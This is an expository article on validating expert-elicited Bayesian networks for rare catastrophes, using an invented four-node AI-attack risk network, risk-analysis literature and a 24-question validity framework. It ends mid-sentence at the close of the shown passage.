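# Validating expert-built Bayesian networks when outcome data are scarce

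## What a Bayesian network is, and why rare outcomes cannot test it

A Bayesian network is a model of an uncertain situation. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows connect the relevant variables, and a set of probabilities that describe how strongly each variable depends on the ones that point to it. A computer can use the diagram and probabilities to calculate how likely any event in the model is, and how that likelihood changes when new facts come in. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, list applications including medical diagnosis, treatment planning and information retrieval. They and many other authors of that period call Bayesian networks "belief networks".

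The probabilities in a Bayesian network can come from data or from expert judgment, so the method is popular in fields with few records. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, name organised crime, conservation and biosecurity among such fields. Forecasts of catastrophe are an extreme case. If an event happens once in several centuries, or has never happened, there are too few outcomes to test the forecasts against, and anyone who wants to rely on the network needs another way to judge whether it is reliable.

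### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable in the diagram is a node with a finite set of states, such as true and false, or low, medium and high. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the parent's state directly affects the probabilities of the child's states. The arrows may not form a loop, so following them from any node never leads back to it.

Coupé and colleagues explain this with a fictitious cancer patient. Metastatic cancer can lead to a brain tumour and can raise blood calcium. Either of these can put the patient in a coma, and a tumour can also cause severe headaches. The network shows each of these links as an arrow from cause to effect. It has no arrow from cancer to coma, which means that once a doctor knows whether there is a tumour and whether calcium is high, learning about the metastatic cancer no longer changes the probability of a coma.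 Statisticians call this conditional independence.

A Bayesian network stores its probabilities in conditional probability tables, one for each node. A table has a row for every combination of states of the node's parents, and each row gives the probabilities of the node's own states for that combination. Coma has two parents with two states each, so its table has four rows. The probability of coma is 0.80 if the patient has a tumour, high calcium or both, and 0.05 if the patient has neither. A node without parents has a single row. Metastatic cancer, for instance, has no parents, and its probability is 0.20.

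Diagram and tables together fix the joint distribution, which is the probability of every possible combination of states. The rule is a product over the nodes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Five true-or-false variables have 32 combinations, so specifying their full distribution takes 31 separate numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to one). The cancer network needs only 11 because some arrows between variables are missing. Omitting those arrows is justified only if the independences this implies are roughly true.

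### A small invented network

The following network is an invention, with no evidence behind its numbers, and small enough to work through by hand. It has four true-or-false nodes:

- C: AI systems have reached some dangerous level of capability.
- A: someone attempts a large attack during the year.
- F: the defences would fail against such an attack.
- H: a catastrophe happens during the year.

Arrows run from C to both A and F, because capable AI makes attacks more tempting and defence harder. Arrows also run from A and F to H, the outcome node, the variable the network is built to forecast. A and F are intermediate nodes between the input and the outcome.

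| Node | State of its parents | Probability that the node is true |
|---|---|---|
| C | (no parents) | 0.20 |
| A | C true | 0.10 |
| A | C false | 0.02 |
| F | C true | 0.30 |
| F | C false | 0.05 |
| H | A true, F true | 0.50 |
| H | A true, F false | 0.01 |
| H | A false, F true or false | 0 |

To get the yearly probability of catastrophe, take the two states of C in turn. If C is true, an attack comes with probability 0.10. The defences then fail with probability 0.30, in which case catastrophe has a probability of 0.5, or they hold with probability 0.70, in which case it has a probability of 0.01:

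P(H | C) = 0.10 × (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.10 × 0.157 = 0.0157

If C is false, the same steps with the lower numbers give:

P(H | not C) = 0.02 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.02 × 0.0345 = 0.00069

Weighting each result by the probability of its state of C:

P(H) = 0.2 × 0.0157 + 0.8 × 0.00069 = 0.00314 + 0.00055 = 0.0037

That is 0.37% a year, or about one catastrophe every 270 years if nothing changed. About 85% of the total comes from the branch where C is true, although C has only a one-in-five chance of being true.

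Averaged over the shared parent, C, the probability of an attack is 3.6% and the probability that defences fail is 10%. Treating the two as unrelated and combining those averages would give 0.21% a year, a little over half the right answer. This estimate is too low because attacks and weak defences tend to occur in the same worlds, the ones with dangerous AI. The two arrows out of C account for that dependence.

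A network can also be used for inference, which means updating its probabilities on new evidence. Suppose an attack has begun but its outcome is not yet known. Setting A to true first raises the probability of C, against the direction of the arrow, from 0.20 to 0.56 by Bayes' rule (0.2 × 0.10 / 0.036). The higher probability of C raises the probability that the defences fail from 10% to 19%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 0.37% to about 10%. These updates can be calculated by hand in a four-node network. The logic is the same in a network with hundreds of nodes, though the calculation needs software.

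### Where the structure and the numbers come from

The discussion above takes the diagram and its nine probabilities as given (nine because the last line of the table covers two rows). Where data are plentiful, an algorithm can learn much of this from records. Where there are no records, experts supply it, and Pitchforth and Mengersen divide the experts' contribution into three parts.

The structure is the choice of nodes and arrows. In the invented network, an expert has decided that AI capability affects the probability of catastrophe only through attacks and defences, so the diagram cannot represent an accident without an attacker.

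Discretisation divides each variable into states. AI capability varies in degree and in kind, but node C has only two states, yes and no. Someone also had to decide how big an attack must be to count as large. Dividing variables this way loses information, and two experts with different dividing lines in mind can give different probabilities for what looks like the same node.

The parameters are the probabilities in the tables.

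Coupé and colleagues found structure easier to get from people than numbers. Interviewers ask what causes what, and experts are comfortable answering. The numbers take longer, and even the large medical literature often lacks them. Medical papers often report how common a symptom is among people with a disease but not among people without it, and a conditional probability table needs both. Disease states that nobody can observe directly tend to have no published figures. The invented network would have the same problem. Records of past attacks in which AI played a part would be little help in estimating how many attacks to expect without it, and the 0.5 probability of catastrophe after a successful attack is not based on any records.

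The size of the tables is a further burden. The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of parents (Renooij, 2001, *Probability elicitation for belief networks*), so a node with ten true-or-false parents has 1,024 rows. Careful methods for eliciting probabilities from people are too slow for hundreds or thousands of questions, and faster methods allow more bias. Overconfidence is worst for probabilities close to 0% or 100%, which include the probabilities of rare catastrophes.

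Existing work on AI risk has this problem. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, uses expert estimates because there are so few data on harm traceable to AI use. It notes that the same shortage makes risk models hard to validate empirically. SaferAI's companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine Bayesian network models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one of these models, and language models playing the part of experts produced estimates at larger scale. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

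### Building the model right and building the right model

Checking a network can mean verification or validation. Verification is checking whether the model on the computer is the one its builders specified, while validation is checking whether that model represents the world well enough for its intended use. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) and Sargent's *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (2015) word the definitions differently but make the same distinction.

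Suppose the expert gave 0.30 as the probability that defences fail under C, but the modeller typed 0.03. The yearly probability of catastrophe would drop from 0.37% to 0.10%. Verification catches this error because someone compares the tables with the interview notes, checks that each row sums to one, and works a small case by hand as above. But if the true figure is 0.6, a verified network still contains the expert's 0.30, and only validation addresses whether that figure is right.

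The use of these terms varies somewhat across the literature. Renooij, for example, uses "verification" for checking whether an expert's stated probabilities are coherent, whether the expert gives the same answers when asked again, and whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. The last check is validation in the sense used here, and she notes that it is often impossible because the events are unobservable.

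According to Sargent, the most important factor in validating any simulation is whether people can observe the system and collect data on it. High confidence usually requires comparing the model's output with the system's output under several different sets of conditions. This is usually impossible for a system that nobody can observe, so he recommends exploring the model's behaviour as thoroughly as possible and comparing it with other valid models. Pitchforth and Mengersen are somewhat more hopeful. They hold that a valid network has to describe the mechanism as well as the output, which gives more than one thing to test, and their framework combines evidence from many partial tests. When data are lacking, people commonly ask the experts who built the network whether they agree with it, which Pitchforth and Mengersen consider necessary but far from sufficient.

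### What event-free years can show

If a network gives a catastrophe a probability of 1% a year and years pass without one, that counts against the network only very slightly.

Take two forecasts, 1% a year and 0.1% a year, and assume that the probability stays the same from year to year and that the years are independent. A forecast of p gives one quiet year a probability of 1 − p, and n quiet years in a row a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio compares how well the two forecasts predicted what happened:

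LR(n) = (1 − 0.001)ⁿ / (1 − 0.01)ⁿ = (0.999 / 0.990)ⁿ ≈ 1.0091ⁿ

The lower forecast gave ten years without the event a probability of 0.990, and the higher one gave 0.904, a ratio of about 1.1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it times this ratio, so a person who began undecided between the forecasts would now favor the lower one by only 52 to 48, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

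To find how long a ratio of 10 takes, set LR(n) = 10 and solve for n:

n = ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.990) = 2.303 / 0.00905 ≈ 254 years

A ratio of 10 is a modest standard, since it raises an undecided person's confidence in the lower forecast from 50% to 91%. The wait gets longer as the forecasts get smaller, because the denominator is close to the difference between the two probabilities. Reaching that ratio between the invented network's 0.37% and a rival forecast of 0.037% would take about 690 quiet years.

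A year with a catastrophe would be far more informative. It would favour the 1% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by a factor of 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, as much evidence as 254 quiet years provide in the other direction. But even if the 1% forecast is correct, the chance of seeing at least one event in a decade is under 10%, and waiting for a disaster is of little use as a test to people who need the forecast to prevent it.

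Years without an event can rule out high forecasts. If the risk is 26% a year, the probability of ten quiet years in a row is only 5%, so by the usual statistical standard a quiet decade is enough to reject any higher forecast. Murray, Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, where the absence of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But the bound falls slowly. It takes about 298 quiet years to reach 1% a year, and most of the serious disagreement about catastrophe may be among forecasts below that.

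The same arithmetic applies to safety-critical software. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing could prove about such a claim. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts, in a particular mathematical sense, from complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so a thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand, and a median time to failure of a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours. In the invented network, the median wait for a catastrophe is about 187 years, so an observer with no other evidence would need 187 years without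 a catastrophe before their own median estimate was that long.

A short test can support a strong claim only if the tester starts with strong beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for a thousand essentially has to believe in the million beforehand. For a forecast of catastrophe, the prior belief is the expert-built network itself, so validation has to focus on the network's contents.

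For some hazards, watching more places gives more evidence. Under the same assumptions, 254 chemical plants watched for one year provide as much evidence as one plant watched for 254 years, if the plants are alike and fail independently. Cheap computing has also made more evidence available for software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid, but noted that testers can now run very long tests on emulators, which shifts doubts to whether the test set-up is trustworthy. They also rejected the idea that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit, since how much one can claim depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence wanted. One can claim little about a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to watch and a simulation of it would be another model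 in need of validation.

Assuming a constant probability is also generous. A 254-year record ending in 2026 would begin in 1772, and nobody would take its first two centuries as evidence about attacks with AI. The National Research Council warns that new conditions can introduce phenomena that a physical model represents badly, so the model's error within the tested range is a poor guide to its error outside that range. In the invented network, a decade without an attack before C became true would provide almost no evidence about the decade after.

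Even an unlimited record of outcomes would leave part of the network untested. If we double the probability of an attack in both rows, to 0.20 and 0.04, and halve the two probabilities of catastrophe after an attack, to 0.25 and 0.005, P(H) is still exactly 0.37%. In this second version, attacks are more common but each is less dangerous, which might call for different precautions. Counting catastrophes could never distinguish the two versions, though counting attacks eventually could.

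## Deciding which claim the validation must support

Two versions of the invented network gave the same probability of catastrophe, although one had twice as many attacks, each half as likely to cause a catastrophe. The difference matters to an emergency planner, who has to prepare for every attack, but not to an insurer who covers only catastrophes. A network could therefore be good enough for the insurer but not for the planner, so a validator has to know what its users want to claim for it before choosing tests.

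### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

People may rely on a network for any of these claims:

- Coherence: the network records what the experts believe, without contradictions.
- Ranking: it puts scenarios or causes in the right order.
- Relative change: it gets the size of changes right, for example that a precaution would cut the risk by 40%.
- Absolute probability: its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the events it rates at 10% actually happen.

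The coherence claim is enough for a group of experts who want to find out where they disagree, or for a funder choosing which question to study next. A validator can test it by comparing what the network implies with the expert's answer to a direct question. The invented network implies a 19% chance that the defences fail once an attack has begun. If the expert behind it answers 5% when asked about that situation, one of the two figures does not reflect the expert's view. The test uses no facts about attacks, so an expert with mistaken but consistent opinions would pass.

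Someone deciding which scenario to monitor, or which of two equally expensive precautions to take first, needs the ranking claim. In the invented network, worlds with dangerous AI contribute more to the yearly risk than worlds without it. With the other numbers unchanged, that order would reverse only if the probability of C were below about 4%, so the expert's 20% could be badly wrong without changing the ranking. This robustness is evidence for the ranking, and so is agreement between independently built networks. Where people can count some of the events, they can also check whether the ones ranked as more common happen more often.

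If the precautions differ in cost, ranking them by how much they reduce risk is not enough to choose between them. Suppose that, when C is true, a deterrence programme would halve the probability of an attack from 0.10 to 0.05, and a defence programme would halve the probability that defences fail from 0.30 to 0.15. The network implies that deterrence would cut the yearly risk by 43% and defence by 40%. If the defence programme costs two-thirds as much, it looks like better value. But suppose the probability of catastrophe when the defences hold is really 0.10, not the expert's 0.01. Deterrence would then cut the risk by 35% and defence by only 19%, so deterrence would be the better buy, even though the network ranked the two effects correctly. Evidence about the size of an effect has to come from cases where something changed, such as exercises in which a friendly team attacks the defences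 before and after an improvement.

Comparing a risk with a legal limit, or with an unrelated hazard such as a pandemic, requires the absolute claim. Evidence for relative changes does little to support that claim. If both probabilities of catastrophe after an attack were ten times too high, the two programmes would still cut the risk by the same 43% and 40%, but the true yearly risk would be 0.037%. Because there is no list of catastrophes to score the forecasts against, the evidence has to come from more frequent events within the network and from the experts' record on other questions.

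The closer an estimate is to the limit, the more accurate it must be. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of an aircraft system that is allowed to develop a dangerous fault at most once per million flight hours. If analysts estimate 0.8 faults per million hours, an error of more than 0.2 could lead them to accept an unsafe system. Likewise, the invented network would satisfy a limit of 0.5% a year, but raising the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.29 would put it over.

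If a network gives every scenario its correct probability, its rankings and relative changes are also correct. If only the total is known to be correct, the rankings and relative changes may still be wrong, because errors in different branches can cancel.

### Matching the world or serving a purpose

Modellers disagree about what would make any of these claims valid. One dispute concerned system dynamics, a method of simulating systems with feedback, such as a fish stock and the fleet that depends on it. Critics had complained that system dynamics lacked formal, objective and quantitative validation tests. Barlas and Carpenter (1990) replied that this complaint presupposes logical empiricism, a philosophy of science in which knowledge is an objective representation of reality, formal procedures can justify a theory, and a model either matches the world or does not.

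They preferred a relativist view, in which a model is one of several defensible descriptions of a situation and people judge it by its usefulness for a purpose. Validation is then partly a social process, in which people gain confidence in the model through discussion as well as tests.

Judging a model by its purpose can be stricter than judging it by its output. In system dynamics, a critic can refute a model by showing that one of its equations conflicts with a known causal relation, even if the output fits the data perfectly. By this standard, at least one of the two versions of the invented network is wrong, although their totals agree. The weakness of judging a model by its purpose is that "useful" can mean almost anything, including useful for reassuring a board of directors.

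The two views can be combined. The network's purpose determines which of the four claims its users need, but every claim except coherence is about the world, and usefulness alone cannot make it true. If a city adopts the wrong precaution because a network ranked it first, the ranking is still wrong, even if the network helped the council reach agreement.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, asked whether risk analysis meets two standard scientific requirements, reliability and validity. Aven, in *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), compares a risk assessment to a measuring instrument made up of analysts, experts, methods and procedures. Reliability is how consistently the instrument measures, and validity is how well it measures what the analysts set out to measure, which depends on how they interpret probability.

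If a probability is a relative frequency, it is the proportion of cases in which an event would happen over a very long run of similar situations. A chemical plant then has a true risk, whether or not anyone knows it, and a valid analysis produces numbers close to that risk, which is Aven and Heide's criterion V1. If a probability is a degree of belief, there is no true number, and their criterion V2 requires instead that the probabilities adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty. A third approach, "probability of frequency", assumes that a true frequency exists and uses degrees of belief to express uncertainty about it.

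According to Rae and colleagues, Aven and Heide concluded that traditional frequency-based analysis is unlikely to meet V1 in practice, and that the probability-of-frequency approach definitely does not. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* applies reliability and validity criteria to three cases, including the siting of a liquefied natural gas plant. It concludes that assessments do not in general satisfy these criteria, although some do under certain conditions, depending on the aim and on how the analysts understand risk.

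The frequency interpretation of probability is especially awkward for events that have no long run of repetitions. At Åknes in Norway, a rock slide of up to 100 million cubic metres threatens the tourist site of Geiranger. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* uses this case to argue that a frequency interpretation is a fallacy when data are so limited, and redoes the risk analysis with an alternative interpretation. The same difficulty arises for global catastrophes.

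Reading probabilities as beliefs removes that difficulty, but meeting V2 supports only the coherence claim. An expert who puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.01% and one who puts it at 5% could both satisfy V2, and a government would still not know how much to spend on prevention. In *On the validation of risk analysis*, a reply to Aven and Heide about improbable but severe accidents, Rosqvist emphasises the expert's mental model, the picture of the system from which the expert derives a probability. A validator can then examine that model as well as the number. A validator can also test many beliefs together, since a person whose 10% forecasts come true half the time is badly calibrated whatever their philosophy of probability.

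### What the record of risk analysis supports

Engineers have faced the problem of unobservable accidents since the 1960s. Quantitative risk analysis (QRA) estimates the probability and size of harm with an explicit model, and a Bayesian network that forecasts catastrophe is one form of it. Engineers have long used other forms of QRA for nuclear reactors and aircraft, so the record of those forms is a reasonable guide to what one could claim for such a network.

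Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, reviewed the theoretical, methodological and empirical literature on the validity of quantitative risk analysis (QRA). They asked which theoretical views of validity exist, which features of an analysis and which frameworks can help to validate it, and what people claim for QRA and on what evidence. They found much less academic research on validity than the wide industrial use of QRA would call for. They also discuss how well the validation methods work, since a favourable peer review is weak evidence that an analysis is valid if reviewers usually miss the errors. Rae and colleagues point out that expert review is typically the only way to find flaws in a risk analysis, and that there is little evidence on how well it works.

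Rae and colleagues searched for empirical tests of quantitative risk assessment (QRA) and graded three claims about it, which they inferred from the stated purposes of real risk reports. The strongest claim is that the estimate of total risk is accurate enough for correct decisions. They judged this false for QRA in general, because teams with the same data about the same plant often produced estimates more than a thousandfold apart. A method whose results vary this much between teams cannot be relied on to give the right answer. Agreement between teams would not have proved accuracy, since they could all be wrong. Some studies compare estimates with outcomes, but only for frequent events within larger analyses.

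A more modest claim is that QRA improves safety more than similar work without numbers does. George Apostolakis, a defender of QRA whom Rae and colleagues discuss, argues that quantification helps analysts prioritise scenarios, communicate, combine knowledge from different disciplines and notice missing information. Those benefits do not require an accurate total, and several very different analyses of one plant might each reveal something useful. But nobody has tested the claim against a control, so Rae and colleagues call it unsupported. They find it plausible that QRA is of some use, but consider that a poor defence of an expensive method. Their findings also cast doubt on the ranking claim, because prioritising scenarios is worthwhile only if the ranking is roughly right.

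Validation is not common practice among safety researchers, and practitioners who attempt it have little clear guidance. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Sadeghi and Goerlandt, 2021) examined 151 articles published in *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019 and recorded whether and how each had tried to validate its model. It found no relationship between validation and the type of model, the country, the industry, the stage of a system's life or the safety concept involved. The p-values ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, meaning that chance alone would produce patterns at least as strong at least half the time. The study could have missed moderate differences because the articles were spread over many categories, but it gives no sign that one industry has a validation routine the others could copy.

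### Grading a particular analysis

A general verdict on QRA does not show whether a particular analysis is good. Since nobody can check an analysis's forecast of a rare accident, Rae and colleagues examine how the analysts did the work. Their maturity model lists 78 possible flaws and groups them into levels by how badly they could undermine the result. To reach a level, an analysis must be free of the flaws at every level below it.

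| Level | Condition of the analysis | Flaws at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Readers cannot reconstruct what the analysts did | The report fails to describe its sources, scope, methods or results |
| 2. Invalid | Flaws outweigh the uncertainty under study | Unrealistic data; omission of human error, software, outside events or causal routes; misunderstanding of the system; models outside their valid scope; contradictions; wrong use of acceptance criteria; misleading conclusions; silence about limitations; no specialists or peer review |
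| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Flaws are about as large as the uncertainty under study | Weak selection of data or elicitation of expert opinion; wrong calculations; false assumptions of independence; neglect of uncertainty or rival models; no plan for checking assumptions later |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people disagree, and current knowledge cannot settle the matter | Disputed data or extrapolations; assumptions that no credible source supports or refutes; suspected causes of harm that nobody can confirm |
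| Ω. Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains | None; no analysis can reach this level |

The invented network is at level 1 because its numbers have no sources. If someone replaced them with estimates from well-documented interviews, the network would be at level 2, because it omits one route to catastrophe, an accident without an attacker, unless the report stated that it covered only attacks. If the report stated that scope and the network had no other level 2 flaws, it would still be at level 3 while its builders ignored rival structures.

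False independence, a level 3 flaw, can produce absurd numbers. The three researchers once came across an analysis that gave a mechanical containment system a 1 in 10⁷² chance of failing on demand. That figure came from assuming that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently and multiplying their one-in-a-million chances of failure. But a single cause, such as a bad batch of steel, could break them all.

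Rae and colleagues compared their list with nine published peer reviews, on subjects from reactor safety to gluten in food. The reviewers had reported 76 of the 78 flaws at least once, so analysts do make these mistakes. It is harder to tell whether the list is complete. It covers the researchers' sources because they added every new error they found there, but peer reviewers may regularly miss other kinds of error. The researchers ordered the levels by their own judgement, and they call the scheme a hypothesis.

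Level 4 is the highest level that the builders of a network about unprecedented catastrophes could hope to reach, and the word "accurate" in the level's name is an overstatement. They could avoid every flaw at the first three levels and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred, because nobody knows the relevant facts. A high level is evidence of careful work. It makes the coherence claim more credible and removes some reasons to doubt the other claims, but it does not show that a probability is calibrated.

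### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Anyone who makes an absolute claim must also say how uncertain the probability is. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, explain why a Bayesian network does not do this automatically. They distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is variability in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) think a probability should be interpreted as a relative frequency when it describes variability and as a degree of belief when it describes lack of knowledge.

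The invented network mixes ignorance with chance. Whether AI has reached the dangerous level is a matter of fact, so the 20% for C reflects ignorance. The 10% for an attack when C is true mostly reflects chance, since attackers may or may not act in a given year. The network's 0.37% is a weighted average of 1.57% if C is true and 0.07% if it is false, and is not the risk in either case. Sahlin and colleagues call such an average a composite probability. A second network could give the same 0.37% from a well-measured accident rate, with no doubt about any of its inputs.

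Under Bayesian decision theory, a person who cares only about this year's expected loss needs only the average risk, 0.37%, to multiply by the size of the loss. Someone deciding whether to pay for a test of AI capability also needs to know that the result would move the risk to 1.57% or 0.07%. A regulator with a limit of 0.5% needs to know this too, because there is a one-in-five chance that the true risk is about three times the limit.

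Sahlin and colleagues sort networks by what their probabilities mean. An epistemic network contains degrees of belief about particular facts, and an aleatory network contains frequencies. A predictive network combines variability and ignorance in unknown proportions. Predictive networks are useful for forecasting and comparison with data, but Sahlin and colleagues advise users to state that these networks do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

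One remedy is to put a probability distribution on each number in the tables. In a study of fish kills, the modellers drew many sets of parameters, built a network from each and reported the spread of the results. Another is to use a credal network, which replaces each single probability with an interval. *System safety assessment under epistemic uncertainty* argues that imprecise probabilities are inevitable when databases or experts conflict. Averaging the experts' estimates can hide the conflict. If one expert puts the probability that a pest is present at 5% and another at 95%, the average is 50%, and a reader who sees only that figure will not learn that they disagree.

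Intervals affect the four claims differently. If the probability of C in the invented network can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50, and the probability of catastrophe after a successful attack anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the yearly risk ranges from 0.046% to 1.4%. That is a factor of about 31, which greatly weakens the absolute claim. The deterrence programme cuts the risk by between 20% and 48%. Deterrence still beats defence at every point in the range, because halving the attacks removes half of all catastrophes in the dangerous worlds, while halving the failures does not prevent the catastrophes that happen when defences hold. A user who only has to choose between two equally expensive programmes could therefore tolerate all that uncertainty.

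These intervals are calculated as if the diagram were correct. A single network cannot represent uncertainty about its own arrows, so Sahlin and colleagues recommend building several with different structures, then either averaging their forecasts or reporting them separately. They also distinguish direct uncertainty, such as a range around the risk, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. Assessors usually express indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats, which should include the validation results.

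Caveats are easily lost when an analysis is used to make a decision. Rae and colleagues imagine a practitioner who reports that the risk is one in a hundred million per year, provided that the estimated failure rates hold and the model is correct. The audience may hear only "one in a hundred million per year".

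## Seven kinds of validity applied to four parts of a network

Pitchforth and Mengersen wrote a list of 24 questions for deciding which validation tests to run and how to report the results in a forecast's caveats. The list is intended for expert-built networks in any field. They took much of it from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measurement, because psychologists have long had to defend tests of things nobody can observe, such as intelligence.

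### An airport network and an unobservable true model

The list came from work with the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service, which wanted more informative reports on its performance at airports. Its managers and operational staff helped build a Bayesian network that models how long arriving passengers take to get through the terminal. Airports are critical infrastructure, so the experts and the modellers needed good grounds for trusting the network.

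Pitchforth and Mengersen assume that a true model of the terminal exists, or a set of acceptable true models, which nobody can observe. This makes validation a measurement problem. A psychologist cannot observe intelligence directly, but can check whether scores on an intelligence test rise with school grades, as they should in theory, and whether they differ from scores for unrelated traits. Similarly, a validator can check whether a network relates to other knowledge as the true model would.

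This view is closer to the idea that a valid model matches the world than to the relativism of Barlas and Carpenter, though allowing for a set of true models brings it nearer to relativism. It is also easier to accept for some parts of a network than for others. Slow baggage delivery keeps passengers waiting, so a diagram can be right or wrong about it. It is less clear that the invented network's 0.5 probability of catastrophe after a successful attack can be right or wrong, because if that number is a degree of belief, it has no true value.

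In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl distinguished four types of validity for psychological tests, and later researchers reclassified them and added others. Pitchforth and Mengersen adapted seven types from William Trochim's version. Because a network has a diagram, many sets of states and sometimes thousands of probabilities, any of which could be wrong, whereas a psychological test usually measures one thing, they divided the network into four parts: structure, discretisation, parameters and behaviour. Behaviour is what the whole network, or a section of it, computes once the other parts are in place.

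Pitchforth and Mengersen also drew on system dynamics, the simulation method that Barlas and Carpenter defended. They took eight validation tests for such simulations, which Barlas had reviewed in 1996, and fitted them into the psychological scheme as special cases. For example, parameter confirmation, in which modellers check individual numbers in a simulation against outside knowledge, becomes a test of the parameters' concurrent validity.

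### The 24 questions

The table summarises the questions. Two of them concern the network as a whole, and only the questions on predictive validity require running it and examining its overall behaviour.

| Kind of validity | Structure | Discretisation | Parameters | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomological (fit with existing research) | For the network as a whole: does it fit into a suitable literature? Which subjects are close to it and which are distant? | – | – | – |
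| Face (looks right to experts) | Are the nodes and arrows what experts or the literature would predict? | Do the states reflect expert knowledge? | Are the probabilities close to what experts would expect? | – |
| Content (covers the subject) | Does it contain all and only the relevant factors and relations? | Does each node have all and only the relevant states? Do the states cover every possible value? | Do the probabilities reflect all the possibilities known to experts and the literature? | – |
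| Concurrent (agrees with a corresponding part of another network) | Does the network, or a section of it, act identically to a network of something related? | Do matching sections use the same states? | Do matching sections use the same probabilities? | – |
| Convergent (resembles models of similar systems) | How similar is the structure to models of nearby subjects? | How similar are the states? | Do comparable nodes have similar probabilities? | – |
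| Discriminant (differs from models of other systems) | How different is the structure from models of distant subjects? Can experts pick out the correct model from several plausible ones? | How different are the states? | Do nodes with opposite meanings have different probabilities? | – |
| Predictive (behaves like the system) | – | – | – | Does the network predict the system's behaviour? Do the states of its nodes match those in comparison models? Is it sensitive to the same things as the system? Does the system show the same qualitative features? Does the network respond correctly to extreme conditions? |

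Nomological validity comes first because establishing it maps the surrounding literature. For the airport network, this includes research on terminals, security and how people find their way around buildings. The map later helps the validator choose comparison models. If a network doesn't fit anywhere on the map, its builders have to explain why it lies outside all known research. Pitchforth and Mengersen expect this to be rare, except in fields such as advanced physics, where new findings often change how the whole subject is understood. A good fit is less reassuring when the literature is largely untested conjecture, as it may be for unprecedented events.

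An airport expert could judge face validity by checking that the network includes baggage delivery time and that it affects the time passengers spend collecting their bags by about the right amount. Pitchforth and Mengersen call face validity the weakest of the seven kinds. It is especially open to criterion contamination, or testing a model against the same people or data that went into it. They recommend keeping some experts out of building the network to review the result. If there are too few experts for that, modellers can ask each expert to assess their own answers from a rival's point of view. Reviewers should also judge the structure, the states and the probabilities separately, because an overall impression does not show where a problem lies.

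Checking content validity can reveal errors that a quick look would miss. If one state of a node means "more than twelve people" and the other means "fewer than twelve", the node has no state for exactly twelve. If the literature usually divides a variable into three levels, a node with only two needs a justification. The invented network has a similar gap in its structure, because it omits accidents that happen without an attacker.

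The requirement to include *only* relevant factors is harder to test. Machine-learning researchers remove as many nodes and arrows as they can without losing explanatory power, which they measure on data. Without data, the builder has to judge what to remove.

The next three kinds of validity depend on comparisons with other models. The airport network shares some nodes and sections with a network of customer satisfaction at the same airport, and agreement between the shared sections would support its concurrent validity. The airport network should also resemble a network of cargo passing through a seaport (convergent validity) and differ from a model of students' progress through school (discriminant validity).

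### Why behaviour comes last

Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend testing the structure, discretisation and parameters before any test of behaviour, and leaving predictive validity until the end. A network's behaviour results from its other parts, so if an unchecked network produces a strange forecast, the validator cannot tell whether an arrow, a dividing line between states or a probability is wrong. Errors can also cancel and produce a plausible forecast, as in the two versions of the invented network that have the same yearly risk but different numbers of attacks.

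They also distinguish validity from reliability, which here means internal consistency. They count some established checks on a network's diagram as reliability tests, including the analysis of d-separation, the graphical rule for finding which variables are independent in a network once others are known. That classification is too narrow, because although a program can list the independences a diagram implies without any knowledge of the world, an expert who then judges whether they hold in reality is testing validity. None of the 24 questions directly addresses these independences, although the question about "all and only" the relevant relations partly covers them. Mistakes about them can matter a great deal. In the invented network, treating attacks and weak defences as unrelated nearly halved the yearly risk.

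### Weight of evidence without a pass mark

Pitchforth and Mengersen treat validity as a matter of "additive strength" and tell the validator to consider the weight of evidence from all the tests. They do not expect a verdict of valid or invalid, because it is often impossible to say whether a network has conclusively passed even one test. They give no pass mark for any question and no rule for combining the answers.

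Bayes' rule shows what such a rule would require. Suppose that a sound network passes a certain test 90% of the time and a badly flawed one passes it 60% of the time. A pass then favours soundness by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If a network passes six independent tests of this quality, the factors multiply:

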